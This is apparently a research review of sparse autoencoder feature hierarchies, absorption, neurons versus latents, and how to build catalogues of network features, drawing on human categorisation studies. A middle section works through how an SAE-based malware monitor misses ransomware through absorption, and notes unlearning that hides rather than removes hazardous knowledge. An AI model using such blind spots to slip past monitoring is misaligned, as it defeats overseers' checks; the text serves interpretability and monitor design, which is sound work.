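Most of the hierarchies had little more than two levels. The matching-pursuit SAE had no hierarchy, even though it reconstructed the activations best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11–14% for the others. It adds latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones missed, so similar latents are rarely active together.

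The ordinary TopK SAE did well on generality and sibling similarity, but its parent and child latents were poorly matched in strength, and the parents were often active without any of their children. The EWG-SAE, which gives groups of latents different sparsity penalties, was no better overall.

Of the two Matryoshka designs, the one with nested dictionaries improved the measures of activity, but its order of parents and children by generality was close to random. The other design requires the SAE to reconstruct the activations with the 64 most active latents, then with 128, and so on. It produced the only hierarchy with many latents below the second level, and its parents usually had an active child.

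Some of that depth may come from duplicate latents. Parents were clearly more general than children at the top of this hierarchy, but generality differed little between lower levels. For about 1,700 latents, more images activated both the latent and a sibling than activated only one of the two. Near-copies of a bird latent would make refinement look frequent even though they didn't distinguish between kinds of bird.

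The H-SAE's built-in hierarchy did worst on generality. Its parents and children were active together, as its design requires, but the parent was the more general latent in almost none of the pairs, far below the 50% expected by chance. This doesn't mean that the H-SAE had learned a good hierarchy in reverse, because many child latents responded to images with nothing obvious in common, and such latents score as very general on this measure.

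Muchane and colleagues' more favourable results don't necessarily conflict with this. They used text, and their largest H-SAE had about 16,000 parents, with 32 active at a time. Grandien and colleagues' version also had 32 active, but out of only 361. Each of its parents was active on nearly 9% of inputs on average, so the children may have been dividing up an incoherent mixture of inputs. A fairer test of the design would use the same proportion of active parents in both studies.

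### How much soft absorption is there?

Parent and child activations were positively correlated on average in every SAE that had a hierarchy, but each SAE also had many parents that became less active as their children became more active. The pattern was similar for all three image networks, which suggests that SAE training causes the problem more than the networks do.

These results probably understate complete absorption. If a bird latent is inactive on penguins, the 90% rule doesn't link it to the penguin latent, so the missing parent doesn't count against the SAE. Lowering the threshold changed the size of the hierarchies and some of the scores, but the ranking of the SAEs stayed much the same.

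Dominance has the opposite problem, since it can fail without any absorption. A network might represent what is special about penguins more strongly than what they share with other birds, and a faithful SAE's penguin latent would then be stronger than its bird latent. Grandien and colleagues give the example of a network that may assign more confidence to the presence of an egg than to the egg having come from a chicken. The correlation is better evidence because it doesn't require the two latents to have the same scale.

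The egg example comes from one of the better hierarchies. Its "bird" latent had children for several kinds of bird, and its "chicken" latent had children for roosters, hens and eggs. An egg isn't a kind of chicken, and the bird group also included angels, presumably because they have wings. In another group, swimming pools and billiards shared the parent "pool", which reflects CLIP's training on captions. Grandien and colleagues' definition allows looser relations than "is a", such as a tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis, so a high score doesn't mean that a parent's properties apply to its children.

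*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a latent's concept as the set of inputs that activate it. Under this definition, one set can contain another even if the two don't match any human categories. Automatic measures can't detect this mismatch reliably, and Grandien and colleagues recommend that people also inspect the hierarchies.

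Their data also consisted entirely of images, even for Gemma 4. An image of a penguin shows feathers and wings, so evidence for "bird" is present whenever evidence for "penguin" is. But a sentence about penguins may not mention any traits they share with other birds, and a language model might activate its bird representation only when that representation is needed. Low implication in text could then reflect how the model works rather than a fault in the SAE.

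## What the findings imply for catalogues of network features

A feature ontology is a catalogue that labels network features and records relations between them, such as parent and child. How much inheritance it needs depends on its use. Someone looking for a penguin latent can start at "animal" and work down, even if the links are loose. The autoencoder that put Stanford under the San Francisco Bay Area would still help a person find the Stanford latent.

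Steering a whole family of features at once requires more from a catalogue than searching it does, because a change to the parent feature has to reach every child. Checking that the catalogue covers a category of danger, such as malware, requires the most, because, unlike a failed search, a missing kind of malware can easily go unnoticed.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested such uses with neurons, the network's own hidden units, instead of latents. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the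 methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An inactive danger latent is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the dangerous knowledge.

### A monitor that misses ransomware

Suppose a network represents malware with a direction *m*. It represents what distinguishes ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, from other malware with a direction *r*. The two directions are orthogonal unit vectors. The SAE has a latent for each, but the ransomware latent has absorbed *m*. A company's monitor flags any text on which the malware latent is above 0.5.

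| Text about | Malware latent | Ransomware latent | Flagged? | Total along *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spyware | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| a computer worm | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| ransomware | 0 | 1.41 | no | 1 |
| baking | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |

If 5% of the company's test texts about malware concern ransomware, the monitor catches 95% of the malware texts but misses every one about ransomware. The overall score looks good, and a larger test with the same mixture would give the same score.

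The obvious repair is to watch the children too. This works only if the catalogue lists ransomware under malware, and a catalogue built from co-activation won't, because the two latents are never active together. The last column uses the decoder directions instead:

$$\text{total along } m = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot m) ,$$

where $z_i$ is the value of latent *i* and $d_i$ is its direction. The ransomware latent has a value of √2, and its direction has a dot product of 1/√2 with *m*, so the total is 1, as it is for other malware. Both factors matter. A rule that linked latents by direction alone could have missed Chanin and colleagues' "short" latent, which made up for its weak alignment by being very active.

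A probe that reads *m* directly from the network's activations would do the same job more simply. Neither method helps if the network doesn't represent ransomware as malware. The company would have to test each kind of malware separately to find that out.

### One tree or several

Ransomware is both a kind of malware and a kind of extortion, and a monitor for financial crime would need the link to extortion. People also organise everyday things in more than one way. *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) reports seven studies of how people classify food. People used kinds, such as vegetables and meats, and occasions, such as breakfast foods and snacks. They sorted foods mainly by kind, though occasions had some influence. Occasions came to mind less readily than kinds, but more readily than categories invented for the experiment. People could use both kinds and occasions for a wide range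 of inferences, but the two were useful for different inferences.

A tree with one parent per concept can place bagels under "bread" or "breakfast food", but not both. Allowing both brings back the problem of the pet canary, which can inherit conflicting properties from its two parents. In *Induction with cross-classified categories* (1999), Murphy and Ross gave people invented facts about both parents, such as that 75% of breads are subject to spoilage from a certain mould, and asked how likely a bagel was to be affected. People used both categories no more than they do when they are unsure which category something belongs to. In those uncertain cases, people generally consider only the most likely category, according to a summary of the research by Hayes, Kurniawan and Newell (2011). People used both of the bagel's categories much more when the procedure drew their attention to the relevant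 property in each.

A catalogue can list two parents for a feature without a rule for combining them, and a researcher can test which parent a network uses. For example, the researcher could tell a language model that most breads but few breakfast foods have an invented property, ask whether bagels have it, and ask again after a conversation about breakfast.

The right parent also depends on the property. Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, told people that one kind of animal had a property and asked how likely another kind was to have it. People thought hawks were more likely to share an anatomical property with another bird than with tigers, but more likely to share a behavioural property with tigers, which also hunt. No single measure of similarity can explain both results. In another experiment, only anatomical similarity affected inferences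 about anatomy, while both kinds of similarity affected inferences about behaviour.

In a catalogue, the link from hawk to bird is therefore a good guide to anatomy but an incomplete guide to behaviour. Some links should carry no properties. *Properties of inductive reasoning*, a review by Heit (2000), reports that even two-year-olds extend a property from one thing to another when both have the label "bird", but not when both are merely wet. Many network features are more like "wet" than "bird". A latent for French text may be active whenever a latent for French recipes is, but there is little reason to expect recipes to inherit anything from it except being in French.

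How readily people generalise a property also depends on how uniform they expect the category to be in that respect. In a study that Heit describes, people who heard that one sample of an invented substance conducted electricity assumed that nearly all samples did. When they heard that one member of an invented tribe was obese, they were reluctant to generalise to the rest. Coley, Shafto and colleagues, in *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, argue that knowledge lets people base such inferences on causal, ecological and thematic relations as well as taxonomic ones. If so, networks trained on a large share of human writing could well use more kinds of relation than any single person does.

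Library science has long had a version of this dispute. *Is an all-purpose classification possible?* (Gnoli, 2025) describes an influential school which holds that every classification reflects a purpose and none is superior to the others. Rice and bamboo are both grasses to a botanist, but a cook or a builder has little reason to group them.

### Does a model have one structure to catalogue?

If a network's concepts changed with every task, a catalogue made from one task would be of little use for another. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested whether concepts change with the task, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The three tasks were listing and checking properties, choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, and rating the similarity of pairs on a seven-point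 scale. From each task they estimated the distances between the 30 items. The table gives the share of the variation in one set of distances that another set accounts for.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Property lists and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Property lists and ratings | 84% | less than half |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | less than half |

The agreement among people is more impressive because the property lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other data came from Americans. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable conceptual core but that language models may not, because models compute each word's representation from its context.

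Most of GPT-3's inconsistency came from the ratings, which also agreed poorly with people's. A model that uses a rating scale badly could produce this result even if its concepts were stable. Averaging over ten people also removes much of the noise from the human ratings. The test is also coarse, because the division between tools and reptiles dominated the human results. GPT-3 accepted 45% of the combinations of a thing and a property, while a model that accepted every tool property for every tool and every reptile property for every reptile would accept about half.

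GPT-3 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Prompting models to reason in steps brought their answers closer to people's, but it made only some of the models more consistent across tasks. Xu and colleagues were later able to predict several kinds of human judgement from one kind of representation, which suggests a more stable structure, but they didn't compare the model's own behaviour across tasks as Suresh and colleagues had.

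Some variation between tasks is also desirable. Suresh and colleagues' three tasks all measured overall similarity, so people had no reason to change their answers. People did change their answers when Heit and Rubinstein asked about both anatomy and behaviour. A network that always used the same distances between concepts would get one of the two wrong. A prompt can also override a taxonomy that a model learned in training. A catalogue therefore needs to record the task and the kind of prompt each link comes from.

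### Latents or neurons

A catalogue also needs units, and in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller SAE lacked information that the latent carries. If the error rises, the latent repeats information that the smaller SAE already had.

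One comparison covered sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". Someone who catalogued only the smallest SAE would therefore have missed whole features as well as fine distinctions.

Some latents in larger dictionaries combine several latents from smaller ones, so the larger dictionaries are not simply better. Suppose a network represents objects with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and activate two per object. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, such as blue squares, and activate only one per object. When Leask and colleagues broke down the latents of a large SAE, the one for rugby split into sports, words starting with "R" and references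 to Ireland. Only "sports" is a parent in the is-a sense, so a program that recorded all three as parents would wrongly classify rugby as a kind of Ireland.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. A catalogue of latents therefore describes one SAE, and the parent and child latents it lists could change if someone trained another SAE on the same network.

Several researchers have recently proposed going back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and used them to trace circuits. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these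 "poles" have one main function and about 7% have two related functions.

Neurons are useful catalogue entries because they come with the network, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size, and because together a layer's neurons account exactly for what their part of the layer adds to the activations. But how specific they are can depend on the network's size. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small one had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars. Latents split in a similar way in wider SAEs, but here the network itself makes the finer distinction. A small model might have a neuron for "bird" where a larger one has neurons for robins and penguins, so a catalogue of one can't simply be copied to the other.

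*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports a more moderate claim. In another Qwen model, a written description of a neuron was enough to distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function, but some had several. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

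That figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or piece of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. A reader of the catalogue might therefore have to consult many more entries to explain a single prediction of a large model than of a small one.

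The wider claim remains contested. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes objections from Chris Potts of Stanford University and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. Potts considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Describing most neurons individually would still not explain how they work together, and their joint effect determines whether a network extends "breathes" from animals to canaries.

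### The case against human categories

If neurons are the right units for a catalogue of network features, human categories may be a poor way to organize it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. No ordinary category contains just those two things, but the neuron's effect on the output is easy to describe. The neuron would therefore look incoherent in a catalogue arranged by what activates each neuron, but not in one arranged by output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

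Other neurons come to detect new inputs through a chain of associations. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". This resembles Wittgenstein's family resemblance. A property that holds at one end of the chain may not hold at the other. A researcher who labelled the neuron "words containing iy" would be wrong about some of the inputs that activate it.

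People can also infer too much from human labels, for example that a latent labelled "bird" ignores bats. If they look only for familiar categories, they can miss what a network represents, as happened with the Othello network. Tigges and colleagues add that whether a neuron counts as having one meaning depends on what people choose to call a single concept. They therefore start from the neuron's role in the computation and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

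These are good reasons not to force every unit into a human taxonomy, but the taxonomy is still needed. A company that has to block help with malware starts from a human category, whether or not the network has a matching unit. A sensible catalogue would keep two separate lists, one of the categories that people need to ask about and one of directions, latents and neurons. A category could then match several units or none, and a unit such as the "John" neuron could be listed without a parent category.

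A catalogue of network features doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. A careful catalogue of a few dangerous categories fits this new aim better than a rough catalogue of everything.

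### Marking the evidence for each link

Different methods can support the statement that penguin belongs under bird, and each is wrong in its own way:

| Evidence | What it consists of | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Label | the unit's label names a kind of bird | units with similar labels can have different effects |
| Co-activation | the bird latent is active when the penguin latent is | absorption hides true links, and very active latents produce false ones |
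| Geometry | the penguin vector contains the bird vector | word counts alone can produce the pattern |
| Intervention | changing "bird" changes answers about penguins | the change may have altered similarity as well as membership |

Features with similar labels can have different effects when researchers intervene on them. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking labels. On a given prompt, only one feature in each group steered the answer. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features seemed to concern blue, but closer inspection showed that one wasn't specific to blue.

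*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which standard methods found brain activity related to social emotions in a dead fish. It points out that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Before adding a link to a catalogue, even one supported by an intervention, a researcher should therefore run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network as a baseline. If the procedure places penguin under bird there too, the link is not evidence of what the network has learned.

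A catalogue should record category membership as a matter of degree, since both people and language models extend new properties to some members more readily than to others. It should still record membership separately from similarity, or bees could rank above penguins as birds. Exceptions, such as penguins being unable to fly, need their own field, or a user who reads only the general properties will miss them.

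Tests of inheritance should concentrate on untypical members. When people are told that all birds have a property, as in Sloman's experiments, typical birds are the most similar to the category "bird", so penguins are at a disadvantage. A 1975 study by the psychologist Lance Rips, which Heit reviews, doesn't make such tests unnecessary, because it concerned inferences from one species to another. Rips told people that all members of one species on an island had a new disease and asked what proportion of another species would have it. The typicality of the second species made no difference once similarity was taken into account.

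Rips also found that people generalise more readily from typical species, such as blue jays, than from atypical ones, such as geese. A user who sees that a link passed a test on robins is therefore likely to assume it also holds for penguins.

### A sample entry

The entry below follows these choices for an imaginary language model. All its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry for "bird" |
|---|---|
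| Scope | the animal, not aircraft or figurative uses |
| Measured on | layer 12, English sentences that name an animal |
| Units | one latent in an SAE with 16,384 latents; one probe direction; no single neuron found |
| Parents | *animal*: label, geometry, intervention. *Flying thing*: co-activation only |
| Children | *robin*: label, co-activation on 98% of inputs, intervention. *Penguin*: label, geometry, intervention; co-activation on only 30% |
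| Degree of membership | robin 0.95, hawk 0.90, penguin 0.60 |
| Similar non-members | bat, bee |
| Properties passed on | has feathers; can fly, by default |
| Exceptions | penguins and ostriches cannot fly |
| New anatomical property of all birds | probability of "yes": robin 0.97, penguin 0.81, bat 0.22 |
| New behavioural property of all birds | probability of "yes": robin 0.90, penguin 0.52, bat 0.35 |
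| Untrained copy | same procedure found no link from robin or penguin to bird |

The "Children" row shows that the latent alone would miss most sentences about penguins, so someone building a bird monitor would use the probe direction instead. The link to "flying thing" helps with searching, but without an intervention there is no reason to expect properties to pass along it. The two rows for new properties show that the model relies on "bird" more for inferences about a penguin's body than about its habits, as people do with hawks.

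Further training could make the entry outdated. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, so the list of units may stay accurate longer than the links between them. Repeating the penguin and bat tests after each round of training would check the links with little effort.
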